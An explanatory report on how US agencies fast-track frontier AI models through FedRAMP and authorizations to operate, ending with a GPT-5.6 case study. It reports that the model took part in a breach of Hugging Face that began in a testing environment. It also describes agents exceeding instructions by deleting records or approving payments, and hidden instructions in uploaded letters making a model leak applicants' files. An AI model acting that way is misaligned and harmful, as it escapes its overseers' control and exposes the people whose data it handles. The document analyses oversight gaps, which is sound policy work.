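# Fast-track approval of frontier AI models for government and regulated use

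## What is a fast-track approval?

A fast-track approval is a decision that lets an organization use a product or system sooner than ordinary review would allow. Medicine regulators have made such decisions for decades, and governments now want them for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers release new ones every few months, and thorough independent testing can take just as long. In the US armed forces, the ordinary approval process for computer systems remains a major barrier to speed despite decades of reform, according to *Outpaced*, an August 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Banks and hospitals also want the newest model, but they answer to a regulator if it goes wrong.

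"Fast track" has no single legal meaning. In all schemes called fast tracks, someone with authority approves something earlier than usual, often without a full new assessment. The important details are exactly what that person approved and what work, if any, the scheme left out.

Suppose a federal agency that pays housing benefits wants to use a model released last week to read applications, compare them with the eligibility rules and recommend whether to pay. The agency's managers would like to start on Monday. The model runs on a cloud service that passed a government security review last year, when it offered only older models.

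### The authorization to operate

A US federal agency needs a signed authorization to operate, or ATO, before it can use such a system. NIST's *security authorization (to operate)* defines an ATO as a senior federal official's decision to run an information system and explicitly accept the risk. (NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the Commerce Department body that writes the government's technical standards.) The signer, called the authorizing official, must work for the government because the decision is "an inherently federal responsibility" under a federal security rule reprinted in Tenable's *Security Authorization*. This means that neither the cloud company nor the firm that audited its service can sign.

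The official uses a file called the authorization package to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Under NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018), the package holds a summary, the security and privacy plans, the assessors' findings on whether the protective measures work, and a schedule for fixing those that don't. The risk includes harm to the agency's operations and property, to individuals, to other organizations and to the nation. At the benefits agency, it would include a stranger reading applicants' bank statements and, arguably, a family losing its home because the software made a calculation error. But the standard package consists of security and privacy evidence, which helps the official judge whether the bank statements are safe but hardly helps in judging the risk of calculation errors.

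The official who signs the approval normally sets an end date, which they can move to an earlier date if concerns grow, and may restrict who uses the system and for what. The approval can be withdrawn if the terms are broken or the monitoring lapses. If the official refuses to sign, the agency cannot use the system and must stop if it is already running it.

### Service, model and use

When the managers at the benefits agency talk about approving "the AI", they are asking for approval of a service, a model and a use.

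The service is everything through which the agency reaches the model: servers, storage, user accounts, networks, and the provider's staff procedures. The main question about the service is whether the data is secure. To answer it, the US government program FedRAMP assesses cloud services once so that many agencies can reuse the result. Under the program's governing policy, a 2024 memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) numbered M-24-15, FedRAMP approval means that assessors have examined a service's security and that agencies may presume it adequate. Approval is expressly "not an endorsement of a product or service".

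Reviewers of a model, meaning the trained system itself, examine what it can do and how it behaves, including whether it could help somebody break into a network, invents facts, or obeys instructions that a stranger has hidden in a document. No federal official has to approve a model before its developer releases it. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a true approval process, which would bar a developer from marketing a model until a regulator had seen experiments on it and given explicit consent, much as the Federal Aviation Administration certifies types of aircraft. Currently, an executive order of June 2026 invites developers to submit models for a voluntary review centered on hacking ability but does not require licensing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). An agency may not know whether the model it uses went through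 this review. The National Security Agency has a key role in the testing, but its deputy director did not say which companies were taking part, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*.

Approving the use means deciding whether this model, on this service, is fit for this task. Under federal policy, this decision is separate from authorizing the computer system. A footnote in OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) distinguishes accepting the risk of an AI use from authorizing the system, and says that one does not supersede the other. The memorandum sets its strictest requirements for "high-impact" uses, in which the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal or otherwise significant effect on somebody's rights or safety. These include decisions on access to housing, insurance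 and credit, as a summary by ML Strategies (2025) noted, so the benefits agency would have trouble arguing that its use is not high-impact. It has to test the AI before deployment and write an impact assessment covering the purpose, the quality of the data, the capability of the model and the likely effects on the public.

A use can still be high-impact even if a caseworker makes the final decision. Keeping a caseworker in that role may also be impractical. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) attributes that view to an information technology official at the Department of Agriculture. Testing the service or the model would not show whether anyone at the agency has time to check the recommendations.

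Good evidence on one of these points can be irrelevant to another. The provider may encrypt every file and log every visitor while the model misreads payslips. A model that did very badly at hacking in government tests may still misapply the rule on shared tenancies. Even if the model applied every rule correctly, the provider could still have left the applicants' files open to the internet. Success at one task also doesn't automatically carry over to another, since summarizing letters is a different job from deciding who gets paid. These points can overlap, though. If the model can open other applicants' files, and a hidden instruction in an uploaded letter can induce it to copy them out, its behavior is also a matter of data security.

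Something close to the invented case happened in August 2026, when OpenAI offered its new GPT-5.6 models for government work through ChatGPT Enterprise, a service that already had a FedRAMP authorization (Kelley, 2026, *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*). Weeks earlier, one of the models had been involved in an autonomous digital attack, which raised a question about the model itself, whereas the authorization was for the service.

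### Where the time comes from

The most obvious way to shorten an approval is to reuse an existing assessment. The benefits agency would rely on last year's review of the cloud service instead of commissioning its own. M-24-15 also lets FedRAMP itself use outside security assessments in place of new ones, mainly for services where a breach would do little harm. OMB likewise tells agencies to reuse one another's assessments of AI performance. Assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence, that a system meets a stated requirement. If nothing relevant has changed since the assessment, reuse sacrifices almost no assurance. If something has changed, the loss depends on how much the change matters, which the old assessment may not show.

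Another way is to approve now and collect the evidence later. NIST's framework lets an official authorize a system for a short period so that staff can test it in live conditions before all the protections are in place. During that period the system might have few users, extra logging or some functions switched off. OMB's AI policy has a comparable exemption for pilots. The pilot has to be limited in scale and duration, the agency's chief AI officer has to certify it, and the people affected should be able to opt out where possible. The benefits agency might run a pilot in one office for three months, with a caseworker deciding every claim. Applicants in that office bear the risk during the trial, and the arrangement works only if somebody gathers the evidence and is willing to stop the trial if the results are bad.

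A scheme can also require less evidence. FedRAMP proposed an entry level, described by Mondaq, at which a provider would submit an existing outside audit and show how it matched a subset of the program's security indicators. This is partly reuse, and real schemes often blend the methods. The waiver in OMB's policy is a plainer example. It lets a chief AI officer excuse a high-impact use from one of the required practices after finding in writing that compliance would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. FedRAMP 20x, the program's faster route, is harder to classify because it replaces much of the written evidence with automated evidence. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* (Will, 2026) reported that the AI company Perplexity received the first full 20x certification in Class C, roughly the old "moderate" level.

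Moving an application up the queue doesn't reduce the evidence that assessors review. They do the same work sooner, and other applicants wait longer. M-24-15 directs the General Services Administration, the agency that houses FedRAMP, to set priorities by agency demand and to favor critical or emerging technologies that agencies might otherwise go without. A press release about "accelerated" approval may describe only a change in queue order, so it is worth checking first whether the reviewers skipped anything.

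### Two meanings of "provisional"

Officials use "provisional authorization" for two quite different things, and the difference matters to anybody relying on one.

In the everyday sense, a provisional approval is a temporary or restricted one, given before all the evidence is in. M-24-15 allows such approvals, which it calls "temporary authorization". Agencies may try out a new cloud service for up to twelve months, after which the approval ends unless the provider is in the process of obtaining a full one. Under the program's current rules, FedRAMP (2026) similarly advises agencies not to authorize a service in Class A, the lowest of four classes, for more than twelve months unless the provider is actively seeking a higher class.

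The Pentagon uses "provisional" differently. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) grants and revokes provisional authorizations for cloud services. Under its *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025), a provisional authorization follows an evaluation of the service, and other officials must use that authorization as a foundation when they judge the risk to their own missions. The evidence about the service may be complete, but the official who wants to use it still has to make a decision. FedRAMP's former Joint Authorization Board issued "provisional ATOs" in this sense too.

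A Pentagon approval, which DISA grants, also covers only one service, never the company as a whole. Software that runs on approved infrastructure inherits that infrastructure's protections, but DISA still requires an assessment of the software itself.

If the cloud company tells the benefits agency that it holds a provisional authorization, the agency has to ask which kind, because one kind leaves work for assessors and the other leaves work for the agency. FedRAMP removed part of this confusion in 2026, when it began to call its own decision a "certification" and left "authorization" for what agencies decide.

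### Reciprocity

Reciprocity means that one body accepts another's assessment instead of doing its own. NIST's *reciprocity* entry describes an agreement among organizations to accept each other's security assessments. In practice, acceptance is often one-way, with agencies accepting the assessments of a central program they use.

Under reciprocity, an agency accepts another body's assessment unless it has a reason to reject it. This is much stronger than merely reading the other body's report, because an official who reads it and then orders a full assessment anyway learns something but saves little time. John Sherman, then the Pentagon's chief information officer, told DefenseScoop that if the Air Force has authorized a company's product and the Navy wants it, the Navy should accept the Air Force's body of evidence unless it finds a "tangible, substantive reason" to think the work poor.

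Congress made that default mandatory for cloud services. An agency must presume that the security assessment behind a FedRAMP approval is adequate for data up to the approved level of sensitivity. It can overcome the presumption by showing that it has a "demonstrable need" for further security requirements or that the file is "wholly or substantially deficient" for the purpose. Since July 2026, FedRAMP's rules have also barred agencies from demanding extra material from a certified service unless the agency's head or a delegate finds such a need and notifies FedRAMP.

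Reciprocity saves an agency from repeating an earlier assessment, but the agency is still responsible for its own decision and has to complete its own ATO process for the system that uses the service. NIST also describes a lighter form of signature for shared systems, the "authorization to use", and the official who gives it carries the same responsibility as one who signs a full ATO. That official is supposed to read the file and consider how old the results are, whether the system will run in a different setting, and how sensitive the new data is.

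### What last year's approval settles

The benefits agency can now sort its questions.

| Question | Does last year's approval of the service settle it? |
|---|---|
| Does the provider protect stored applications and control who can open them? | Presumptively yes, up to the approved level of sensitivity and while the provider keeps up its monitoring duties |
| Did installing the new model change the service? | No. The agency needs notice of any significant change and a look at what differs |
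| Has the agency chosen safe settings on its own side? | No. It has to review the provider's configuration guide and apply it |
| What can the new model do, and how does it behave under attack? | No. The model did not exist when the assessors did their work |
| Does it apply the housing rules correctly, for every kind of applicant? | No. The agency has to test this task |
| Will caseworkers have the time and knowledge to catch its mistakes? | No. The answer depends on the agency's staff |
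| Is the remaining risk acceptable? | No. The agency's own officials have to decide, for the system and for the use |

The agency can probably answer its open questions about the use of the model, even though the rule against demanding extra material limits what it can ask the provider. OMB foresaw that agencies would often lack access to a model's code and training data, and told them to test in other ways, such as querying the service and observing the outputs. The agency could run a few hundred old applications whose correct outcome it knows through the new model and count the errors, without asking the provider for any documents. That would take longer than the weekend, but perhaps not much longer. Testing how the model behaves when someone deliberately tries to misuse it is a larger job, and few benefits agencies employ people who could do it.

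## How does the US fast track for cloud AI services work?

The benefits agency can rely on others' work to answer one of its questions, whether the cloud service protects the files that applicants upload. OMB created FedRAMP in December 2011 to answer that question once for the whole government, under the motto "do once, use many times". *Modernizing the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP)* (Young, 2024, memorandum M-24-15) reports that by July 2024 agencies had reused FedRAMP approvals hundreds of times across more than 300 services.

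### The presumption of adequacy

FedRAMP operated under a memorandum alone for eleven years, until Congress put it into law in December 2022 with the FedRAMP Authorization Act. The Act also created the presumption that a FedRAMP assessment is adequate, which is now in the U.S. Code section titled *Roles and responsibilities of agencies*. An agency head who finds a file seriously deficient must record the reasons in the package from the agency's own review.

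This presumption means that officials who want to be cautious have to justify it. Relying on a good first assessment saves the government a lot of duplicated work, but if the assessment was poor, every agency that relies on it repeats the mistake, and the presumption gives each of them a reason not to check.

M-24-15 also extends the presumption of adequacy to reviews of products built on certified services. If a software company builds a case-management product on a certified AI service, reviewers should presume that the existing assessment of that service is adequate, and can concentrate on what the company added.

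According to the text of the Act on FedRAMP's site, the sections that govern the program will also expire five years after enactment, on December 23, 2027, unless Congress intervenes. The program could probably continue under an OMB memorandum, as it did before 2022, but an agency that ignored a FedRAMP assessment would then be departing from a policy rather than breaking a statute, as it would today.

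### The older route

FedRAMP's original route is now called Rev5, after the fifth revision of NIST's catalog of security controls, which are the individual protective measures a system should have. FedRAMP's 2023 lists had 156 controls for services at the Low level of sensitivity, 323 at Moderate and 410 at High, according to Elevate Consult's *FedRAMP Controls*.

A provider on this route usually needs a sponsor, an agency willing to authorize the service first. The sponsor completes its own ATO for the service and sends FedRAMP the signed letter, and FedRAMP then reviews the file so that other agencies can use it. Sponsorship is a considerable burden on the first agency and mostly helps later ones. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, a trade group, said in 2024 that several agencies sponsored none of the cloud services they used.

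FedRAMP (2025) reported that in October 2024, the start of its 2025 fiscal year, final authorization was taking more than a year and sometimes nearly two. A newcomer could expect the whole process to take two to three years, if it found a sponsor. Nearly 90 services were waiting, and FedRAMP planned to finish 50 that year.

### What a provider does under 20x

FedRAMP announced 20x in March 2025, piloted it, and then opened it to everyone under a single rulebook, the Consolidated Rules for 2026, which it released in June 2026. The rules have applied to new 20x certifications since July 4, 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) explains that they will apply to existing certifications and new Rev5 ones on January 1, 2027. FedRAMP will accept no new Rev5 applications after June 11, 2027.

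The provider first lists its service on the FedRAMP Marketplace, the program's public catalog, and picks a class. Under Rev5 the levels of sensitivity determined how many controls a provider had to document. Under 20x the class mostly determines how much proof it has to give. The certification rules published by FedRAMP (2026) set these minimums:

| Class | Nearest old level | Outside assessment | Automated checks for each indicator | Record of past results |
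|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | None; a new entry level | An existing audit from the past 12 months; a fresh assessment is optional | Optional | Optional |
| B | Low | Completed in the past 3 months | At least 1 recommended | Recommended |
| C | Moderate | Completed in the past 3 months | At least 2 required | 6 months |
| D | High | Completed in the past 3 months | At least 4 required | 18 months |

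Next, the provider has to meet the Key Security Indicators, which replace the long list of controls. Each indicator describes a result. "Logging Changes" requires the provider to log and monitor modifications to its service. "Adopting Passwordless Methods" requires users to sign in without passwords where feasible, and otherwise with a strong password and a second proof of identity that resists phishing. "Ensuring Least Privilege" requires the provider to limit each user or device to the resources it needs, and to keep reviewing that access.

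FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) contains more than forty of these, a few of them optional. The drop from 323 controls to forty-odd indicators doesn't necessarily mean that providers have much less to prove, because one indicator can relate to many controls. "Ensuring Least Privilege" alone refers to about fifty related controls and sub-controls in the NIST catalog. The main difference is that a control prescribes a fairly specific measure, whereas an indicator leaves the provider more room to choose how to get the result and how to show it.

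On the 20x route, a provider uses automated validation to show that it meets a security requirement. On the Rev5 route, a provider might write a paragraph stating that all staff use a second proof of identity, and an assessor might look at a sample of accounts. A Class C provider on 20x needs two automated methods to show the same thing. For example, one program could read the sign-in settings of every account each night, and another could search the logs for anyone who got in with only a password. These checks would catch a lapse that a yearly review might not find for months. But the provider builds the checks, and a badly designed one can keep reporting success when the requirement isn't met.

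The requirement for past results also has a gap. A Class C provider is supposed to supply six months of measurements, but if it has none when it first applies, it only has to have the measuring tools in place and agree to meet the requirement later. A first certification can therefore rest on very little history, and this is likely to be the case for a new AI service.

The third-party assessor, whom the provider usually pays, has to judge whether the protections work and whether the checks measure what they should. When 360 Advanced assessed Perplexity's service, it examined the indicators, the automated methods and the machine-readable evidence, according to EconoTimes' *FedRAMP Lists Perplexity’s Platform as Class C Certified* (2026). If an assessment is past the three-month limit but no more than nine months old, the assessor may update it by reviewing only what has changed. Rev5 applicants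 also need an independent assessment, so 20x mainly changes what the assessor examines.

Class A is the exception, and it is the part of 20x where the savings come most clearly from lower requirements. A provider can enter with either a SOC 2 Type II report (a common commercial audit of whether a company's security measures worked over a period) or an assessment from GovRAMP, a program similar to FedRAMP for state and local government. The provider must address seven Key Security Indicators directly and explain how its existing audit covers the other rules. No FedRAMP-recognized assessor has to review the result.

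The provider then applies directly to FedRAMP with a package it has verified within the past seven days. It doesn't need an agency sponsor, because 20x uses a path in M-24-15 that lets FedRAMP's director sign an approval for the whole program when several agencies are likely to want a service. On the sponsored Rev5 route, an agency issues an ATO before FedRAMP gives its approval, while on 20x FedRAMP certifies the service before any agency has committed to using it. This removes the worst bottleneck in the old system, but it also means that no agency official has to examine the service for a real task and sign for the risk before other agencies can use it.

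After certification, the provider publishes regular reports on the state of the service, each giving the date of the next report. A review meeting takes place every quarter, though Class A providers may skip it. From January 2027, an independent assessor must also assess every indicator at least once a year. FedRAMP has said that in Rev5's earlier years, providers wrote custom reports for individual government customers. The new system is meant to let all government customers read the same material. Separate rules cover changes to a certified service, such as a new model.

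The last step is still the agency's own ATO. Once the benefits agency's official has signed the ATO letter, the agency must send a copy to the General Services Administration (GSA).

### Priority for conversational AI

In August 2025, while 20x was still a pilot, FedRAMP let some AI services go to the front. The government's Chief Information Officers Council had asked for this in a letter on August 12, and the scheme took effect six days later. It was for chatbots and similar services that federal staff would use routinely. FedRAMP (2025) set five conditions, and a service had to meet all of them:

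- It had to offer the features that large organizations expect: single sign-on, automatic creation and removal of user accounts, access rights that depend on a person's role, and real-time usage analytics.
- It had to keep customers' data separate and protected. Anything a model learned from training on a customer's data could not leave that customer's environment without permission.
- At least five of the large agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act had to want it, or the Chief Information Officers Council had to recommend it.
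- Agencies had to be able to buy it through GSA's Multiple Award Schedule, a standing set of government contracts.
- It had to be able to meet the requirements for a 20x authorization within two months of being accepted for priority.

None of these conditions covers the model's accuracy or safety. An earlier priority scheme for generative AI went slightly further. According to GSA's *Making access to AI a priority* (2024), the scheme's designers dropped a plan to compare services on set benchmarks but still wanted a model card, a document in which the developer describes the model's intended uses and limitations. FedRAMP took the scheme's page down in January 2025, citing a presidential order that rescinded earlier orders.

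The 2025 scheme mainly changed the order in which FedRAMP reviewed providers. Accepted providers had to submit the same material as other participants in the first 20x pilot, but FedRAMP gave them extra help and let them submit outside the normal window. GSA acknowledged that the effort would affect the timelines of FedRAMP's other projects. GSA's deputy administrator, Stephen Ehikian, said 20x would cut the process "from months to a few weeks".

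OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise was the first service added to the list, on September 2, 2025. *Perplexity becomes second AI platform cleared for FedRAMP prioritization* (Nazzaro, 2025) reported on November 19 that Perplexity, which sells an AI search engine, was the second. FedRAMP's public list still included only ChatGPT in June 2026, so it doesn't show whether Google's Gemini for Government also used the fast track.

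### Which services got through

Every 20x certification before July 2026 was a pilot certification, granted while FedRAMP was still working out the rules. A full certification means the service met the Consolidated Rules. The Marketplace did not publicly mark pilot certifications until October 21, 2026, according to FedRAMP's changelog (2026).

| Service | Accepted for priority | First 20x certification | Position in early November 2026 |
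|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform | September 2, 2025 | January 9, 2026 (pilot) | Pilot, Class C |
| Gemini for Government | No public record | January 21, 2026 (pilot) | Pilot, Class B |
| Perplexity Enterprise and API Platform | November 2025 | February 1, 2026 (pilot) | Full, Class C, as of October 28, 2026 |
| An Anthropic service | No public record | None | Preparing for certification |

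FedRAMP's listing for ChatGPT gives the January date but not the class the service held then. OpenAI (2026) announced on April 27 that it had reached the Moderate level, now Class C, for both ChatGPT Enterprise and the API that lets other software call its models. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP* describes a separate version for agencies that has fewer features than the commercial product and a web application that offers only the chat mode. M-24-15 had said that FedRAMP should not push companies to make special government editions, partly because agencies benefit from the work companies put into their main products.

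Google's case shows why an agency has to check what a certification covers. FedRAMP's *Gemini for Government* listing puts the service in Class B. According to Google Cloud's setup instructions, the service may handle only publicly releasable information of minimal sensitivity under that certification, which rules out an applicant's bank statements. But Google Cloud's *FedRAMP overview* says the same product also has a Rev5 approval at the High level as part of Google's wider cloud, and the benefits agency could start from that approval. The overview also lists FedRAMP itself as the independent assessor for the 20x certification, although an outside firm would normally be expected in that role.

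Anthropic is at an earlier stage than "pending application" might suggest. Will counted it among the makers of nearly 100 products that had begun the process by November 3, 2026. The Marketplace lists these products under "initial implementation", the stage when the provider is still setting up its offering. A provider has to be listed before it can apply, so some of these providers may not have submitted anything for review yet.

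On the same date, seven services had Class A certifications under the new rules, and Perplexity had the only full Class C certification. Another 12 services had pilot certifications in Class B, and about 14 had them in Class C. No service had a full Class B certification or a 20x certification of any kind in Class D. FedRAMP has since announced a pilot for another class, G, after consulting on services that government bodies offer themselves.

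Pilot certifications have also lasted longer than planned. FedRAMP (2025) intended the first ones to last twelve months. Flock Safety, which makes license-plate cameras, was one of the first four holders that FedRAMP (2025) announced in July 2025, and still had its pilot certification sixteen months later. The new rules apply to existing holders from January 2027, but the certification rules give them a grace period until their first independent assessment after that date.

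### How long it took

ChatGPT was supposed to receive its 20x Low authorization by early November 2025, about two months after it joined the priority list, but its certification came 129 days after it joined. Even if all work stopped during the government shutdown from October 1 to November 12, the process still took about twelve weeks. The Moderate announcement came nearly eight months after acceptance. Perplexity's first certification came about 74 days after its acceptance was reported, which was closer to the predicted "a few weeks", but that estimate was optimistic for both.

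They were still much faster than Rev5 authorizations, which had been taking one to two years. It is less clear how much of the speed was due to 20x, because both companies got special help and FedRAMP was handling few 20x cases. By the end of September 2025, it had received 27 submissions under 20x and authorized 13 services, compared with 131 authorizations under Rev5 that fiscal year.

FedRAMP aims to decide within 30 days of receiving a provider's package. By September 2025, it had already cut its final review of Rev5 packages to less than 30 days by moving nearly all its staff onto the backlog and focusing on whether agencies had the information to judge the risk, instead of trying to eliminate all risk itself. A quick final review is therefore possible without 20x, the new route. The time savings specific to 20x come earlier, because the provider doesn't need to find a sponsor and has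 less to write. The 30 days exclude that stage, as well as the time the provider spends building its checks and working with an assessor.

FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) gave August 31 as the opening date for Class B and Class C applications, and Perplexity's full certification dates from October 28. If Perplexity could not apply before August 31, the review took at most 58 days. However, Perplexity had already been through the pilot, and a company starting from nothing would need longer to prepare.

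The program as a whole has run behind schedule. In September 2025, FedRAMP expected to open 20x to all Low and Moderate services by the end of March 2026, but it did so five months late. It had also planned a pilot for the High level, now Class D, for that summer, but was still publishing draft requirements for comment in mid-October.

Certification does not show when anyone started using a service. The Marketplace recorded one agency approval letter for ChatGPT, two for Gemini for Government and three for Perplexity. FedRAMP says agencies already use the pilot services widely but, as Will reported, admits it lacks the data to show this. Agencies may not be sending in their letters, or use may be narrower than FedRAMP believes. The Marketplace stopped publishing reuse figures in July 2026. A benefits office waiting for its own ATO has no public figure for how long that last step usually takes.

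## Does approving a service approve the model inside it?

FedRAMP certifies a cloud service, and the certification stays in force when the provider adds a new model to that service. The provider normally has to notify its federal customers, but the notice may come two weeks after the model is added. FedRAMP doesn't require anyone outside the company to test the model before it is added, so each agency has to find out for itself whether the model is fit for the job.

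### What an assessor examines

FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026) requires a provider to list everything in its service that is likely to handle federal customer data or affect the data's confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality means outsiders can't read the data, integrity means nobody can alter it improperly, and availability means the people who need it can reach it. The listed items make up the service that FedRAMP certifies. If the list includes another company's system, the provider must explain why it uses that system and how it limits the possible harm to the data.

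The machines that run a model belong on the list because the benefits agency's files pass through them. The model's behavior matters under this rule only if it affects the data. If the model misreads a payslip and recommends rejecting a family's claim, the payslip is still confidential, unaltered and available, so a security assessor has nothing to report. Security assessors usually understand integrity as protection against improper changes, not as accuracy, though one could argue that a false recommendation corrupts the case record. The rule also doesn't cover a model's ability to help somebody break into a network, unless the agency's own data is at risk.

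It is less clear whether manipulation falls within FedRAMP's scope. A careful assessor would want to know whether a hidden instruction in an uploaded letter could make the model leak other applicants' files, or whether an agent, meaning a model that takes actions by itself, could delete records it only had to read. An agent that approves a payment when the caseworker asked for a draft has also exceeded its instructions, but probably without harming any data in the sense FedRAMP uses. The scope rules don't mention AI models, so the provider and the assessor decide whether to test for these things.

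The rules also exclude most software that agencies install on their own computers, unless the provider fully manages it. OpenAI offers agencies a desktop application with a coding mode and automations, which let a model do more by itself than it can in the chat-only web version. The rules cover the servers behind that application but may not cover the application itself.

FedRAMP had more than 150 rules in May 2026, in addition to 46 security indicators, according to its *Changelog* (2026). It expects assessors to check every rule that applies and to report which "risks or limits matter to a potential customer". An assessor who noticed that a model obeys hidden instructions could include that in the report, but the provider usually pays for the assessment and has little reason to ask for that test.

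### How the rules treat a new model

Providers used to need the government's permission to make significant changes to a service. When FedRAMP proposed to end this, it called the request process "a devastating bottleneck". It also blamed the process for pushing companies to build separate government editions of their products. In February 2026, FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) opened a replacement to all providers, who can now notify customers instead of asking their permission. The replacement also has a decent security case, since customers are stuck with the worse version of the software while a provider waits for permission to improve it.

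A change counts as significant if it is likely to have a substantive effect on a system's security or privacy, as Davis Wright Tremaine explains. Under FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026), the provider puts each such change into one of four categories:

| Category | When the provider must give notice | FedRAMP's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | No formal notice | Regular patches, normal fixes and improvements |
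| Adaptive | Within 10 business days after finishing | Adding models to an approved AI service, if federal data doesn't reach any new service |
| Transformative | At least 30 business days before starting, again at least 10 before, and within 5 after finishing and after completing the checks | Adding an AI capability that affects federal data in a new way, such as training on it |
| Class change | Notice isn't enough; the service needs a new assessment | Moving the whole service from one certification class to another |

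Adding a model is therefore usually an adaptive change. FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notifications* (2025) gave the same example in December 2025, and FedRAMP kept it when it updated the page in October 2026, so it isn't an oversight from hurried drafting. The category depends on where federal data goes. A model that writes slightly better letters and one that can attack computer networks therefore belong in the same category if both run on the same approved service.

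The example covers *adding* a model, but FedRAMP doesn't specify what happens when a provider replaces the model behind an existing chat window. Under the rules, replacing one component with a similar one is an adaptive change, and a model swap would most naturally fit that category. But a provider could argue that a small update to an existing model is a normal improvement, which would make it a routine change that requires no notice. An agency could argue that a much more capable model "alters the service risk profile", which is one of FedRAMP's tests for a transformative change.

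The provider decides which category a change falls into. Draft guidance from May 2025, FedRAMP's *RFC-0009 Significant Change Notification Technical Assistance*, made the provider "solely responsible" for this choice and let it skip consulting an assessor if it chose "adaptive". Under the current rules, the provider must keep a record of how it evaluated the change and show it to FedRAMP on request. But the provider still has an incentive to avoid choosing "transformative", because it would then have to wait about six weeks before starting the change.

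### What an agency can do with the notice

The notice must include the category and the reason for choosing it, the effect on customers, the plan for checking the affected protections, the name of the person who approved the change, and a copy of the company's impact analysis. For an adaptive change, it must also cover any new risks or weaknesses the provider found. An official at the benefits agency could learn that the service had a new model and that the provider had checked the access settings afterwards, but wouldn't necessarily learn whether the new model makes more mistakes with shared tenancies, because FedRAMP asks for an analysis of business or security impact.

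An official who is unhappy with a change has few options. Agencies can't veto an adaptive change, and they usually hear of it only after the provider has finished making it. FedRAMP can make a provider delay its changes or seek approval in advance, but only under a formal agreement such as a corrective action plan. The December 2025 rules also required providers to let agencies opt out of transformative changes "whenever feasible", but that wouldn't have covered an ordinary new model, and the 2026 rules have dropped the requirement.

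FedRAMP's *Agency Use* (2026) lets officials seek clarification and ask general questions about the certification data, but the rule against demanding extra material probably stops them from requiring evidence such as the developer's own results on hidden instructions.

The agency can still stop using the service. FedRAMP's *Collaborative Continuous Monitoring* leaves each agency to decide whether its authorization should continue. A May 2026 draft of FedRAMP's agency rules required officials to review each of the provider's regular reports against the risk they had accepted, and to email FedRAMP if their concerns might lead them to stop using the service. Dropping the whole service over one model is a large step, particularly if hundreds of caseworkers use the service for other things.

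A smaller step would be to stay on the old model. A software team that calls models through an API names the model in each request, so it can keep using the old one for as long as the provider offers it. People who use the chat window have only the choices that the provider and their own administrators give them. GovRAMP, FedRAMP's state and local counterpart, asks vendors in its *AI Self Reporting Addendum* whether administrators can delay a model update or stay on a previous version. The form doesn't require a "yes", but the answer would be useful to have before signing a contract.

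### GPT-5.6

OpenAI announced its Moderate certification in April 2026, when GPT-5.5 was among the most powerful models it offered to agencies. It unveiled GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners in late June. The government had asked for a staggered rollout, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026), and the public release followed on July 9. Federal use was reported in August, but an OpenAI spokesperson told Kelley that federal customers had the models one day after the public, which would be July 10. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) made several of the models available to all its staff in late July.

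On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had caused a breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). The attack began in a testing environment and involved GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the three new models, among others. Agencies had had access to GPT-5.6 for eleven days by the time of the disclosure.

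The incident is mainly evidence of what the model can do if its safeguards fail. It doesn't show that the model would attack anyone from a benefits office. Axios concluded that models can carry out complex operations like this particularly when developers remove the safeguards, and OpenAI presumably keeps them on in the product it sells to agencies. Even so, an official who had signed an ATO based on an assessment from GPT-5.5's time might reasonably have wanted to reassess the model.

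Nobody involved has publicly described a new FedRAMP assessment. Kelley's sources said GPT-5.6 was added under the existing certification. The government did test the model itself before the broad release. The Next Web's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* describes weeks of testing while about 20 partners had a preview. But that testing was for the decision on broad release, and there is no public sign that the findings reached the officials who sign ATOs.

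OpenAI had said in April that it would use change notices to add features to its government service. If it treated GPT-5.6 as an adaptive change and completed that change on July 10, its notice was due by July 24, three days after OpenAI disclosed the breach. The pilot rules and the new rules set the same deadline. So an agency could have had the model for two weeks without formal notice, and OpenAI would have broken no rule. Officials who followed the news would have known sooner.

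With a "transformative" label, OpenAI would have had to send its first notice in late May, about a month before it showed GPT-5.6 to its partners, to give agencies the model on July 10. If it had sent the notice when it unveiled the model in late June, federal access would have begun in early or mid-August. Agencies would have waited a month longer than the public, the kind of delay FedRAMP wants to end. They would also have known about the Hugging Face breach before the model arrived. That would have been luck, because no reviewer would have found the breach by reading the notice, but a waiting period does allow time for problems to become known.

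The public record doesn't show whether OpenAI sent a notice, which category it chose, what its impact analysis contained, or whether an outside assessor saw the change. It also doesn't show whether FedRAMP, HHS or any other agency re-examined the service after July 21. FedRAMP doesn't require companies to publish their change notices, so these gaps don't mean that OpenAI skipped a step.

FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, spoke about the incident two days after the disclosure. Waterman said that companies unable to fix dangerous flaws quickly should not sell to agencies, according to SC Media's *FedRAMP director warns tech companies against selling to federal agencies* (2026), which adds that FedRAMP expects providers to deal with serious internet-facing flaws within two to four days. That is a sensible response to faster attackers, but it doesn't address whether agencies should reconsider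 a model that had just been one of the attackers.

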